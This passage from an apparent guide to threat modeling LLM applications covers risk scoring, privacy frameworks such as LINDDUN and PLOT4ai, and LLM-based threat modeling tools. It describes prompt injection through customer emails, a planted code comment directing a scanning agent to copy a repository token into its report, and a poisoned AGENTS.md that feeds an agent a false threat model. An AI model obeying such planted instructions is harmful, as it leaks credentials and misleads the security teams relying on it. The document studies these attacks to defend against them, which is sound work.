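Moia and colleagues also rated a longer list of threats with the OWASP Risk Rating, which gives more weight to the attacker's skill and motive. The two methods often disagreed, and OWASP's labels were usually higher. Several threats were "critical" under OWASP, but none were under CVSS. Because OWASP sorts likelihood and impact into bands before combining them, a threat can also get a lower label than another with a smaller combined value. One threat with a value of 33 was "medium", while another with 24 was "high".

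The researchers accept that their scores involve judgement and describe them as references rather than exact measurements. They also note that CVSS gives an insider threat the same score whether a company runs the model on its own servers or on a cloud provider's, even though more people have access in the cloud. In explaining one changed score, they write that an attack that wastes a user's paid tokens becomes more severe in the device scenario, but their tables show its score falling from 6.9 to 4.8.

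The CVSS base score also does not include a measured success rate. Attack complexity can be only "low" or "high", so an injection that works on 2% of attempts and one that works on 60% may receive the same value. A team scoring attacks on a language model should record the tested rate next to the score.

### Impact first, likelihood second

In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft argues that multiplying impact by likelihood doesn't work for very large-scale systems. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may still occur thousands of times a day in a global service, yet multiplying a severe impact by such a small probability makes the threat look safe to ignore. Microsoft instead recommends using impact to decide which threats to deal with first, and likelihood to choose the kind of response. Teams may handle rare but severe failures through manual escalation and human review,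 while frequent failures need automated controls. Every threat gets a response plan, however unlikely it is.

The advice helps correct ratings like "2 × 5 = medium", and it is particularly useful for attacks. A failure that ordinary users trigger once in a million messages may be easy to repeat for an attacker who knows the wording, so its frequency in normal use is a poor guide to the risk.

The one-in-a-million argument applies only to very large services. Thousands of failures a day at that rate require billions of interactions a day, and a retailer that answers 2,000 emails a day would see such a failure about once every 500 days. The argument is also a weak objection to multiplying likelihood by impact. The calculation needs the expected number of failures, which is the probability per interaction times the number of interactions, and the mistake is to use the probability alone. A global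 service that multiplied impact by thousands of failures a day would not dismiss the threat.

Impact alone may also fail to distinguish between threats. Almost any injection could expose a customer's data through some chain of events, and three of the four risks in the healthcare study have an impact of 4 or 5. Moia and colleagues start from the opposite concern, that no organisation can afford to eliminate every threat and that some attacks cost more than they would earn.

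Suppose, with invented figures, that the support assistant gives the wrong returns period in 1% of its 2,000 daily replies, at an average cost of $15 each. These errors cost the retailer $300 a day, or about $110,000 a year. Suppose the assistant also reveals another customer's address once every 500 days, at a cost of $20,000 each time, or about $15,000 a year. Ranking by expected cost puts the wrong returns period first, while Microsoft's rule puts the address first. Microsoft's order seems better here, because the retailer's costs leave out most of the harm to a customer whose address reaches a stalker, and nobody can undo that harm. Expected cost is a reasonable way to rank threats whose damage the retailer can repair.

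Neither rule accounts for the effort a fix requires. Filtering retrieved tickets by customer account takes little code and prevents most address leaks, so the retailer should probably do that first, whichever rule it uses.

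## Privacy threat modeling with LINDDUN and PLOT4ai

Suppose the retailer puts every control in the support assistant's STRIDE table in place, so refunds go to the right customers and no ticket reaches a stranger. The marketing team then has a model read two years of support emails and pick out customers who seem to be ill, pregnant or short of money, so it can send them offers. Many of the customers would object, but an analyst using STRIDE would find nothing wrong, because the marketing staff have permission to read the tickets and the system does what its owners want.

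Privacy threat modeling protects the people the data is about, so the company that runs the system can be a source of threats. STRIDE, by contrast, covers threats from people who exceed their permissions.

### The seven classes

LINDDUN is a privacy counterpart to STRIDE. Mina Deng and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and KU Leuven, a Belgian university, still maintains it. Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* calls it by far the most widely known method of its kind. Its name combines the initials of seven classes of privacy threat. The meanings below follow Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026), in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*.

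| Class | Meaning | Example in an LLM application |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Joining data or actions to learn more about a person or group | An assistant's notes turn separate complaints into a profile |
| Identifying | Learning who someone is, through a leak, deduction or inference | A model works out who wrote an anonymous staff survey |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to attribute a claim to a person | A transcript proves that an employee asked about addiction treatment |
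| Detecting | Deducing someone's involvement by observation | A model's answers show that its training data included a patient's record |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, processing or sharing too much personal data | An agent sends a whole conversation to a tool that needs only a date |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Not informing people about the use of their data, or giving them no say in it | Customers can't see or correct what an assistant noted about them |
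| Non-compliance | Departing from law, standards or good practice | A company trains a model on conversations without a legal basis |

Older descriptions of LINDDUN use names such as "linkability" and "detectability", and slides on the Eclipse Foundation's site show the updated names. Data disclosure is broader than STRIDE's information disclosure because it doesn't require an unauthorised reader. For example, a company causes it by collecting more data than it needs. According to the Open University, most companies think mainly of data disclosure and non-compliance and are much less aware of the other classes.

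Non-repudiation is a goal in STRIDE and a threat in LINDDUN. The STRIDE table for the support assistant recommends logging every context window, so that staff can show which text led to a refund. With the same log, a customer who mentioned a miscarriage to explain a return can never deny having done so. MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools* suggests asking whether people can act without creating permanent records, and whether logs last longer than necessary.

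The two methods conflict less if the retailer keeps the amount, the order number and the rule that allowed the refund for as long as a dispute is possible, but deletes the email's wording much sooner. After the deletion, though, nobody can investigate an old prompt injection in detail. Logs can also protect customers, for example when an assistant promises a refund and later denies it, so deleting everything at once would be a mistake.

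### The procedure

Kim Wuyts, one of LINDDUN's developers, set out the procedure in slides for CIF Seminars (2020). It resembles STRIDE-per-element, with more guidance after the initial checklist:

1. Draw a data-flow diagram.
2. Use a mapping table to find which classes to check for each element. In the original table, external entities, who are usually people, get linking, identifying and unawareness. Processes, data stores and data flows get every class except unawareness.
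3. For each class that applies, go down its threat tree, which divides the class into more and more specific causes.
4. Rank the threats.
5. Choose mitigations.

LINDDUN PRO, a more detailed variant, examines each interaction as a combination of a source, a data flow and a destination. LINDDUN's threat trees, unlike attack trees, include causes that don't require an attacker.

Analysts must also be willing to dismiss threat classes. In *Question 2*, part of a worked example from NIST, the US standards institute, someone sends a person's sample to a technician known for work on a particular disease, which could link the sample to that disease. The analysts record this as L.2.2.1, the threat tree's code for profiling an individual. They dismiss the other classes with reasons, such as that the workflow can't operate unless the sample stays identifiable. Writing down the reasons lets a later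 reviewer notice when one no longer holds.

For the last step, privacy engineers have eight general strategies. Four change the data (minimise, separate, abstract and hide), and four change how an organisation treats people (inform, control, enforce and demonstrate). Each strategy covers more concrete tactics, design patterns and technologies. For example, stripping data is a tactic under "minimise", and software that removes names from text is one way to do it.

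Bellemans, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Right Tool for the Job* that the link from a threat to the right technology is weak. LINDDUN's guidance maps only whole threat classes to mitigations, so most of the detail in the threat trees goes unused. Later researchers built finer guidance for the classical classes, but when they tried three selection methods on a robotaxi service, they found none adequate.

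### Three flows in the support assistant

The flows to check are the customer's email entering the prompt, the model's notes entering memory, and the prompts entering the vendor's logs. The assistant's diagram ends at the hosted model, so the analyst has to add a data store for those logs.

| Class | Email into the prompt | Notes into memory | Prompts into the vendor's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | The complaint joins the customer's order history | Notes build a profile over several complaints | The vendor can connect one person's emails over months |
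| Identifying | None: the retailer must know who wants a refund | None: notes belong to a named account | Names and addresses identify customers to a company they never dealt with |
| Non-repudiation | None: a refund claim needs an author | A passing remark becomes a recorded statement | The log keeps the customer's exact words |
| Detecting | None: only the retailer's own software sees this flow | A reply that mentions an old complaint reveals it to anyone who shares the inbox | An entry shows that a person complained at all |
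| Data disclosure | The whole email goes in, though an order number and a reason may be enough | The model saves details that no later reply needs | The vendor receives notes and old tickets too |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Customers may think a person reads their email | Customers can't see or correct the notes | Customers don't know that the vendor exists |
| Non-compliance | Health details get no extra protection | Notes have no deletion date | The vendor keeps prompts for longer than the retailer promised |

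The dismissals in the email column are valid only for the customer. If she writes that a coat was for her brother, who is in hospital, the email also identifies him, though he has never contacted the retailer. An analyst should go through the table again for other people mentioned in the text.

A few changes deal with many of these threats. Code can replace names, addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the prompt leaves the retailer, then put the real values back into the reply. This makes it harder for the vendor to identify the customer, but the story about the hospital stays in the prompt. Saving each note as an order number and a reason from a fixed list limits prompt injection and also keeps personal remarks out of memory. The retailer depends mostly on its contract to limit the risk from the vendor's logs. The contract can set a short retention period and forbid training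 on the prompts.

The refund request to the payment company needs the same attention. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a study of privacy in agents' tool calls, describes over-sharing as the most pervasive threat at this boundary and free-text fields, such as notes and descriptions, as its main route. If the refund tool has a "reason" field, the model may write the customer's illness there. The payment company can then analyse that information even while following the agreed protocol. Removing the field or limiting it to a fixed list of values prevents this.

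The non-compliance row is only a starting point for legal work. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, considers LINDDUN robust and mature but found drawbacks in using it to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and to carry out the impact assessments the law can require. It has proposed a variant, LIINE4DU, which has different threat categories and focuses on people's rights and freedoms.

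### PLOT4ai

PLOT4ai, short for Practical Library of Threats for Artificial Intelligence, is a deck of cards that the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá first released in 2022. LINDDUN GO, a lightweight card version of LINDDUN, inspired it. The threats are written as specific questions, which a team answers about its own system to find out which threats apply.

According to *PLOT4AI* (2025), a blog's summary of the library, it contains 138 threats in eight domains:

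- data and data governance
- privacy and data protection
- bias, fairness and discrimination
- safety and environmental impact
- cybersecurity
- ethics and fundamental rights
- transparency and accessibility
- accountability and oversight

Liao and colleagues also report 138, based on a November 2025 visit to the site. Some descriptions still give 86, the size of an earlier version.

Only one PLOT4ai domain is mainly about privacy. For the support assistant, the others could cover issues that STRIDE and LINDDUN do not, such as whether it handles complaints in poor English as fairly as other complaints, or who is responsible for a wrong refund decision. PLOT4ai's questions also don't require a diagram, so people outside engineering can join in.

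Liao and colleagues note that PLOT4ai, which works without a diagram, offers no method for deriving concrete threats from a system's design. A card could prompt the retailer to ask whether it shares too much personal data with third parties, but the retailer would need the diagram to see that old tickets from other customers travel to the vendor in the same prompt. A team could use the cards early, when it decides whether to build a feature, and LINDDUN once it has a design.

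### Extending LINDDUN to generative AI

LINDDUN's general categories leave analysts a lot to work out in a new field. *Leveraging the domain experts*, by Sion, Van Landuyt and Joosen, therefore proposes specialising LINDDUN's threat knowledge by domain. Liao and colleagues, from KU Leuven and Huawei, have since done this for generative AI. They derived six common attacker models from a review of about 60 research papers, and analysed an HR chatbot that answers employees' questions about leave and company policy.

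| Who learns what | Share of papers | Counterpart in the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The system learns from a user's input | 13% | The model asks for details that a refund doesn't require |
| A user learns from the system's output | 45% | A reply reveals another customer's ticket |
| A company that fine-tunes a model recovers its pre-training data | 13% | None, unless the retailer fine-tunes a model |
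| A malicious model extracts data from the application around it | 4% | A backdoored model leaks tickets |
| An agent exposes data to outside tools or other agents | 13% | A hostile email makes the assistant send out order details |
| Someone with access to a model's internal computations reconstructs the data | 24% | A thief recovers ticket text from the index's embeddings |

Research has concentrated on users who extract data from a model. Liao and colleagues observe that real systems also expose data at the boundaries between components and between companies, which fewer papers examine. The privacy threat from the embeddings is easy to miss because they look meaningless, so a team may protect them less carefully than the tickets they came from.

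Some privacy leaks don't involve an attacker. Liao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time, and ChatGPT 57%, in contexts where people would not. Those rates are weak evidence about current models, but this kind of leak belongs in a threat model because it can happen while every component works normally.

The extension adds nine specific causes to the threat trees:

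- Data disclosure gains two. Internal data structures such as embeddings may be reversible, and a model may fabricate personal data that people take as accurate.
- Unawareness and unintervenability gains five. People may be unable to access training data about themselves, or to correct or delete it, and the same two problems arise for personal data that a model has made up. The fifth is interference with personal decisions, for example by a chatbot that tells an employee their holiday is approved and later denies having told them.
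- Non-compliance gains two, for the EU AI Act and for AI standards.

It also adds 100 examples, which may matter more to engineers than the new causes do, because an engineer who doesn't know what "detecting" could mean for a chatbot can read a concrete case.

Liao and colleagues first found 127 threats to the HR chatbot with ordinary LINDDUN PRO. They then tested the extended version on a multi-agent personal assistant that books travel and writes messages for its user. Three researchers found 98 threats, and two industry practitioners reviewed the list. None of the threats required a cause missing from the extended version, and only 9 relied on the causes it had added.

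Liao and colleagues take the low share as support for extending LINDDUN instead of replacing it, which is reasonable. But the test doesn't show how much the extension helps other people, because all the analysts were involved in the study and no other group analysed the assistant with plain LINDDUN. The analysts also knew the new examples, which may have helped them find some of the other 89 threats.

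### Memorised training data

A language model can store parts of its training text in its weights and repeat them. If the retailer fine-tuned a model on old tickets, a reply could contain another customer's address even if the system never retrieved that ticket. The model would also be vulnerable to membership inference.

*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) argues that LINDDUN doesn't cover attacks such as membership inference and the recovery of records. Liao and colleagues place these attacks in the existing LINDDUN classes, with membership inference under detecting and the recovery of records under data disclosure. Their classification seems right, since membership inference fits the definition of detecting almost word for word. *PriMod4AI* itself assigns every attack it adds to the closest LINDDUN class.

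A diagram doesn't show this threat. It has an arrow from the tickets to the fine-tuning process and another from the model to the customer, but only someone who knows that models can memorise training data will see that the tickets' contents could reach the customer. PriMod4AI tries to supply this knowledge by having a language model examine each data flow using LINDDUN's threat trees and a second collection of attacks on models, drawn from about 30 sources.

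Savaliya and colleagues tested it on face authentication and autonomous driving, so its value for LLM applications is unknown. They had no expert list of correct answers, so they measured how far two language models agreed. Agreement was moderate, with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, at 0.75 and 0.69. These scores overstate agreement because two threat names counted as the same if the words they shared made up more than a fifth of all the words in both. "Model inversion attack" and "model extraction attack" would count as the same threat, although the first reconstructs personal data and the second copies the model.

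The retailer would want training-data confidentiality in the formal sense, which compares a model with one trained without a given record. Noisy training methods based on differential privacy approximate this, but Bellemans and colleagues note that a company using a model through a vendor's interface can't apply them. The retailer could remove personal details from tickets before fine-tuning. It could also avoid fine-tuning on tickets and use retrieval to supply the facts, with a filter on who may see which ticket.

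### Inferring personal attributes

The marketing team's project is a case of attribute inference. One customer asked to exchange a dress for a larger size and return a case of wine, and the model inferred that she was pregnant, although none of the customers had written "I am pregnant".

LINDDUN can cover this too, because linking includes profiling and the definition of identifying mentions inference. Analysts may still miss it, since they usually look for sensitive fields and the diagram labels this flow "an email". The health information doesn't exist until a model produces it, so the usual advice to collect fewer attributes also has little effect. Bellemans and colleagues point out that existing selection guides include a question about whether the system needs every attribute it uses, which assumes that someone chose to collect them. Replacing names with placeholders doesn't help much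 either, because the clues remain in the email's content and the retailer can reconnect them to the account.

The extended LINDDUN does include this threat, under the attacker model in which the system learns from a user's input, but it doesn't recommend controls. PLOT4ai's questions about ethics and rights may be more useful here, because the harm lies in the marketing project's purpose, and a diagram shows the project only as another process that reads past tickets. Controls that limit purpose are mostly organisational, such as a rule that support emails are used only for support. Code can enforce part of this by denying marketing staff access to the tickets and restricting notes to the fixed list of reasons.

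### Deleting what a model has learned

Suppose a customer asks the retailer to delete everything it holds about her. The asset inventory lists past tickets, the retrieval index, memory and the logs, and LINDDUN's check of the vendor adds the prompts the vendor stores. Someone can find and remove the records in each of these, although the retailer may have to keep some order data for its accounts.

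If the retailer has fine-tuned a model on her tickets, the weights hold no separate record of her, and in general nobody can selectively remove one person's data from a trained model. The original LINDDUN class covers people who can't have their data erased, but the usual remedy is a form or a settings page. Bellemans and colleagues warn that this may satisfy the requirement only superficially. The extended version identifies the exact cause but again provides no mitigation.

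A retailer that fine-tunes can handle deletion requests by discarding the tuned version and tuning a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining tickets, perhaps once a month to cover all the requests since the last round. It needs provenance records to identify which tickets belong to a customer who asks for deletion. Retuning doesn't remove anything the vendor's model learned about that customer in pre-training, which only the vendor can address. Bellemans and colleagues recommend that guidance state openly where no adequate mitigation exists, and the retailer's threat model should do the same.

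Made-up personal data is even harder to fix. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that she returned a coat late, there is no record to correct, and blocking that sentence won't prevent a similar one tomorrow. Ordinary code can check the dates, amounts and order numbers in a reply against the retailer's order database before the reply is sent. Claims about a customer's character or honesty can't be checked this way, so the retailer could instruct the model not to make them and have staff review replies that do.

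## Language models as threat modeling assistants

Filling in the STRIDE and LINDDUN tables for the support assistant takes expert time, and analysts will leave out attacks they have never heard of. Developers have therefore built tools in which a language model writes the first draft. One of the earliest, STRIDE GPT, dates from April 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered security agents that write a threat model from a customer's code.

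### The common pipeline

Most of these tools follow roughly the same steps:

1. The user supplies a written description, a diagram or source code.
2. The tool extracts the components, the data flows and sometimes the trust boundaries.
3. It adds threat knowledge, such as the STRIDE classes or OWASP's list of LLM risks.
4. A language model writes threats for each component, usually with mitigations.
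5. A person reviews the draft.

Newer tools add steps. For example, *ThreatForest* (2026) builds attack trees, runs fixed checks between stages and prompts a person to validate the work at three points.

Errors in the second step are the hardest to notice, because a reviewer sees no row for a component the tool never found. The release notes for STRIDE GPT describe one such failure on crAPI, a practice application with six services. The tool selected files for the model in alphabetical order, so one directory filled the whole sample. The analysis left out two services, but the tool reported the run as complete.

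The third step can supply too much text. Jedrzejewski and colleagues, who proposed the ThreMoLIA tool, warn that important details get lost when a tool retrieves too many documents, and that some text may not fit in the context window. They also cite research showing that language models prefer text written by other models. If a company stores its AI-written threat models for reuse, the model may therefore favour them over the engineers' own documents.

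In the fourth step, models often write threats that would fit any system. According to the slides *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, a useful description pinpoints the design flaw, proposes a mitigation, argues why the threat matters and fits the specific system. For the support assistant, "An attacker may use prompt injection" does none of this, whereas "A customer's email enters the ticket index, and retrieval later puts it into another customer's prompt" shows the developers where to look.

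Models also invent details, such as an encryption setting that the system lacks. STRIDE GPT now gives its agent a fixed catalogue of attack technique numbers so that the agent doesn't make them up, and checks every piece of code the agent quotes against the file on disk. This check confirms that the code exists, but not that it is vulnerable.

Two runs of a model on the same system can also produce different results. Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude Security*, describes the product's scans as "stochastic by design", because the agent adapts its analysis each time. If a threat disappears from this month's draft, the team can't assume that someone fixed it.

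All of this leaves a lot to the reviewer, but none of the earlier experiments that Mbaka and Tuma surveyed had studied how to support people who judge a list of threats. One practical aid is to label the source of each claim. The threat model of Apache Magpie (2026), an open-source project, separates claims that a maintainer has confirmed from claims that someone inferred from the code. Under its rules, an inferred claim is never enough to close a vulnerability report. A retailer could apply the same rule to a language model's output.

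### ThreMoLIA

ThreMoLIA is a tool for threat modeling applications that contain a language model. Researchers at Sweden's Blekinge Institute of Technology are developing it with Ericsson, the telecoms company. The 2025 design by Jedrzejewski and colleagues has four components:

- Data aggregation collects design documents, diagrams and threat models from earlier sessions or similar projects.
- Retrieval finds the documents that bear on the user's request.
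- Prompting combines these with standing instructions and a reasoning strategy.
- Quality assurance checks the output and gives it a "health score".

For quality assurance, the designers want to test how the output changes when the input does, because nobody has a correct answer to compare a new threat model with. Renaming a database, for example, shouldn't make its threats disappear. But they concede that the field lacks established measures of a good threat model, which the health score depends on.

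*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026), the first test of the finished approach, avoided the problem by using applications with known flaws. The test set includes 7 flaws in AzureGoat, a cloud application, and 63 in VulnBank, a banking application with an AI customer support feature. ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, and Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library, received the same architecture and data-flow diagrams. An expert then decided whether at least one threat in each tool's output described each flaw.

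| Application and input | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank, basic input | 46 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| VulnBank, with some project documentation | 54 of 63 | Not tested |
| VulnBank, with more documentation | 52 of 63 | Not tested |
| VulnBank, last two results merged | 58 of 63 | Not tested |

ThreMoLIA's merged result found 65 of 70 flaws, against 39 for Microsoft's tool. Its best single configuration found 61. The drafts also varied. If the merged result simply combines the two lists, they had 48 flaws in common, and 10 of the 58 appeared in only one of them.

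The clearest difference was in VulnBank's AI support feature. Microsoft's tool missed all 10 flaws in that feature, while the best ThreMoLIA configurations covered them all. This is good evidence that a library without AI threats is a poor starting point for an LLM application.

The ThreMoLIA evaluation is weaker evidence about the quality of the drafts. It counts only the flaws that a tool covers, so a longer list of threats can raise the score but never lower it. Adamov and colleagues reasonably argue that a threat without a matching flaw isn't a false positive, since a system has no fixed number of valid threats, but a reviewer still has to read every threat. They renamed both applications in case GPT-5 had seen them in training, which helps only if the model couldn't recognise them from their design. They also built ThreMoLIA themselves, and they left measuring precision, analyst effort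 and time to later work.

### ASTRIDE

ASTRIDE, the platform that adds a seventh class to STRIDE for attacks on agents, builds threat models from architecture diagrams. Bandara and colleagues fine-tuned three vision-language models to read the diagrams. Each model separately lists threats, affected components and suggested mitigations. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, then reconciles the three lists into one threat model.

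Using several models should reduce the influence of any one model's mistakes, but the published prompt gives gpt-oss the three models' threat lists and not the diagram. From the lists, gpt-oss can drop a threat that looks implausible or settle a disagreement, but it can't detect the omission if all three models overlook the memory store. The three models are also likely to overlook the same threats because they learned from the same examples.

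Those examples were about 1,200 program-generated diagrams with labelled threats, two thirds of which were used for training. During training, validation error was up to three times the training error, which Bandara and colleagues acknowledge as a sign of overfitting. The models may have learned patterns specific to the program's diagrams, which look quite different from a real team's whiteboard sketches.

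The evaluation of ASTRIDE compares a few outputs from before and after fine-tuning. On one diagram, Llama-Vision found only prompt injection before fine-tuning, and also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use afterward. This shows that the model learned to mention the kinds of threat in its training data, which were the ones the designers had in mind. Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification", but they don't report precision or recall, or compare its output with an analyst's own list of threats.

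### STRIDE GPT

Matthew Adams made STRIDE GPT for people who may have no diagram, and he discussed the tool in the SE Radio episode *Matthew Adams on AI Threat Modeling and Stride GPT* (2024). In the simplest case, a user describes an application, including how people log in and whether it faces the internet, and gets a STRIDE table. The tool can also write attack trees, DREAD scores and test cases.

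Since version 0.18, the tool can turn a description into a data-flow diagram. The user corrects the diagram before the model looks for threats, which is less work than correcting the twenty threats that follow from it. For the support assistant, a developer could use this step to separate prompt assembly from the rest of the system.

The other addition, from version 0.16, is an agent that reads source code. A stronger model plans the analysis, cheaper models examine one subsystem each, and the stronger model then looks for threats that span several subsystems. Version 0.20 fixed several flaws that could mislead a reviewer. Before that, the agent couldn't read past the first 50 kilobytes of a file, and the results didn't distinguish a subsystem whose analysis had crashed from one with no threats. Now each subsystem's entry records whether the analysis finished, ran out of budget, failed or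 never started. Commercial tools may well have had similar bugs that their makers never published.

### Agents that read a repository

OpenAI revealed its agent as Aardvark in October 2025. It became Codex Security on March 6, 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Security Agent*). In July, OpenAI published the code of the command-line tool but restricted access to the scanner itself (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*). In September, the cloud version began reviewing new commits continuously (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*). In late October, OpenAI's help page for *Codex Security* still described the product as a research preview. By November, a plugin called Defense Factory could also check proposed changes before a team merges them (Help Net Security, 2026, *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and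 vulnerability fixes*).

The agent reads the repository, writes a threat model and uses it to guide a search for vulnerabilities. It then tries to reproduce each one in an isolated environment and proposes a patch for a person to review. The document OpenAI calls a threat model is fairly short. *Improving the threat model* asks for the entry points and untrusted inputs, the trust boundaries, the sensitive data paths and the areas to review first. This answers Shostack's question "What are we working on?" and leaves "What can go wrong?" to the scan. A team that needs a full threat model, with planned responses to each threat, still has to write the rest.

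The agent uses the short text to choose where to look and how seriously to rate what it finds. Anthropic's Claude Security, in public beta for enterprise customers, works similarly. Anthropic warns that Claude writes the threat model from code and "can miss deployment context". In the retailer's case, the repository contains the refund tool but may not show whether the email provider rejects forged addresses or how many employees can edit the policy documents. Both products let teams correct the text, and the developers should do so before they trust a scan that finds no problems.

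Conventional scanners also have trouble with code that contains a language model. They follow data from an input to a dangerous operation, but they lose track of it at the model call because the code doesn't show that an email can cause a refund. *ACaM* (2026), a research tool that infers what an agent can do from its code, concludes that ordinary static analysis is inadequate for such code unless the analyst explicitly represents the step from the model's input to its actions. It lists 107 distinct paths to running an attacker's code and 15 access control failures across 43 agents. One of those failures was an order look-up without authentication that exposed other customers' data, which is the flaw that the support assistant's tool runner has to prevent.

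OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positives fell by more than half during the private beta and that one customer's scans produced 84% less noise. Both figures are about reported vulnerabilities, so they provide little information about the threat models, and the announcement doesn't give the starting rates.

### Comparisons with human experts

Few studies compare LLM-written threats with those found by experts, and those that do tend to report worse results than the developers' own tests. The most direct comparison is *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025), which ran six tools on two biometric authentication systems and compared the 56 resulting threat models with four sets of threats from novice and expert analysts. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but "relative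 performance is low", and the tools were particularly poor at finding the threats that experts found. The choice of prompt mattered about as much as the reasoning ability of the underlying model.

Three of these researchers had earlier built PILLAR, a tool that automates LINDDUN, so the study isn't wholly independent, though they had little reason to invent a result that reflects badly on such tools. Software did the matching by comparing the meaning of sentences, which makes the study easy to repeat, but it could miss a correct threat in unusual wording or accept a vague one.

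*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested o1, o3 and Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, about 31 per system. The models produced plausible threats, including some that weren't on the list of known threats, but lacked the depth and reliability of experts.

Two other studies tested a narrower task, sorting threats to 5G networks into the right STRIDE classes. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best accuracy among five models was 72%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 were more precise, while Sonar and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed fewer correct classes. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models, including some adapted to the field. Larger models usually did better, but not consistently enough to rely on, and some outputs were invalid.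 Classifying a threat is easier than finding it, so these scores probably overstate how well the models would do at threat modeling as a whole.

The developers' own tests look like this:

- *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024), for banking systems, reports precision and recall of 0.73 for a fine-tuned Llama model, compared with below 0.6 and below 0.30 for three GPT-based tools. The test measured how well the output matched a catalogue of NIST security controls, which is a different thing from finding the threats an expert would find.
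- *Auspex* (2025) asked subject-matter experts to rate its threats, including whether each was a false positive. They agreed that the descriptions were clear and mostly agreed that the tool improved threat modeling.
- Adamov and colleagues found the 65 of 70 known flaws described above, with an expert judging the matches.

Experts' opinions of a draft are better evidence of its readability than of its completeness, because a reader looking at a list of good threats can't easily see which ones are missing. Vendor surveys about whether professionals trust AI-written threat models are even weaker evidence, because the vendor usually chooses whom to ask and how to word the questions, and people can trust a draft that is wrong. The same caution applies to the customer testimonial from Netgear in OpenAI's announcement.

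Saving time is the main reason to use these tools, but it is also their least measured benefit. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* concludes that models can speed up the writing, but a team's net saving is the writing time saved minus the time spent checking the draft. A ten-minute draft with 98 plausible threats could easily take a day to review.

Most of these results are also for models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better. But the experts' advantage seems to come partly from undocumented knowledge of a system, which a stronger model reading the same documents won't have. For now, the evidence supports using a model to add to a human list, but not to replace it.

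### The assistant needs its own threat model

A threat modeling assistant reads documents and code from many people, may hold credentials and sometimes runs programs. It is therefore an LLM application with the same weaknesses as the retailer's support assistant, and a security team uses its output to decide what to examine.

Before version 0.20, STRIDE GPT had a vulnerability that could have exposed access tokens. When an automated build system downloads a repository, it can leave a token in a configuration file inside the .git folder, which the agent's file tools could read. An attacker could have put a comment in the code instructing the agent to open the file and copy the token into its report. The release notes contain no reports of exploitation, and the tools now reject every path into .git folders, including disguised ones.

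Poisoning the threat model may be a greater danger than stealing data. Under a published copy of OpenAI's *Security Threat Model* instructions, an agent that finds an existing threat model or clearly authoritative guidance should save it unchanged and stop. That guidance can come from AGENTS.md, an instruction file in the repository. An attacker who contributes to the retailer's code could add a line there saying that the refund service accepts only verified requests and needs no review. If the agent treats the file as authoritative, later scans could start from the attacker's description. By the least-trusted-input rule, a threat model drafted from a repository deserves only as much trust as the least trusted person who can write to that repository.

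User feedback can also introduce errors into a threat model. OpenAI says that when a user changes the severity of a finding, Codex Security can use this to refine the threat model for later scans. An employee who marks several refund flaws as minor, whether carelessly or dishonestly, could lower the priority of similar flaws in future. ThreMoLIA's store of past threat models carries the same risk, because one wrong entry can end up in the drafts for other projects.

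Both vendors limit what the agents can reach. Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code* describes an agent that works on a temporary copy of the code in an isolated container. People have to approve the patches. These measures protect the repository better than the threat model, which developers can edit and may not reread. The retailer could keep the threat model under version control, require a second person to approve changes, and exclude instruction files that outside contributors can edit.

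Confidentiality also matters, because an attacker could use a finished threat model to decide where to start. Anthropic states that Claude Security doesn't support its zero data retention option, so the retailer should add Anthropic's copy to its own asset inventory. STRIDE GPT can run on a local model instead, which keeps the documents in-house but may produce a weaker draft.

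## How the adapted methods compare when tested

Most tests of the adapted methods have come from their own designers. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues instead applied three methods designed by other people to the same real system. This was the small or medium-sized company's system, mentioned earlier, that reads customers' emails and writes market reports.

The researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, in June 2025 and got 337 results. They narrowed these to 137 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 8 by reading the full texts. Each paper had to be in English, come from an established venue, describe a method based on a system's architecture, and cover threats relevant to generative AI. The search was too early to include Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's STRIDE-AI or the extended version of LINDDUN. MAESTRO probably did not meet the venue requirement, since an industry body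 published it on its own site.

### How the three methods work

In *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), Ericsson researchers analysed a planned service that would let 6G mobile networks offer AI to customers. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram and sorts the assets into data, models, environment and processes. Each group has a list of threats based on STRIDE, with mitigations. The lists include known attacks on models, such as poisoning, extraction and membership inference.

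*ADMIn.* The name stands for attacks on dataset, model and input. Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), in *ADMIn*, start from known attacks because they think an asset inventory suits vendors better than organisations that only use AI software. Their standard diagram shows ten steps in developing such software, from gathering requirements to monitoring the deployed model, and the analyst deletes the steps that don't apply. The remaining steps are then checked against nine types of attack:

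- Data: exfiltration and poisoning.
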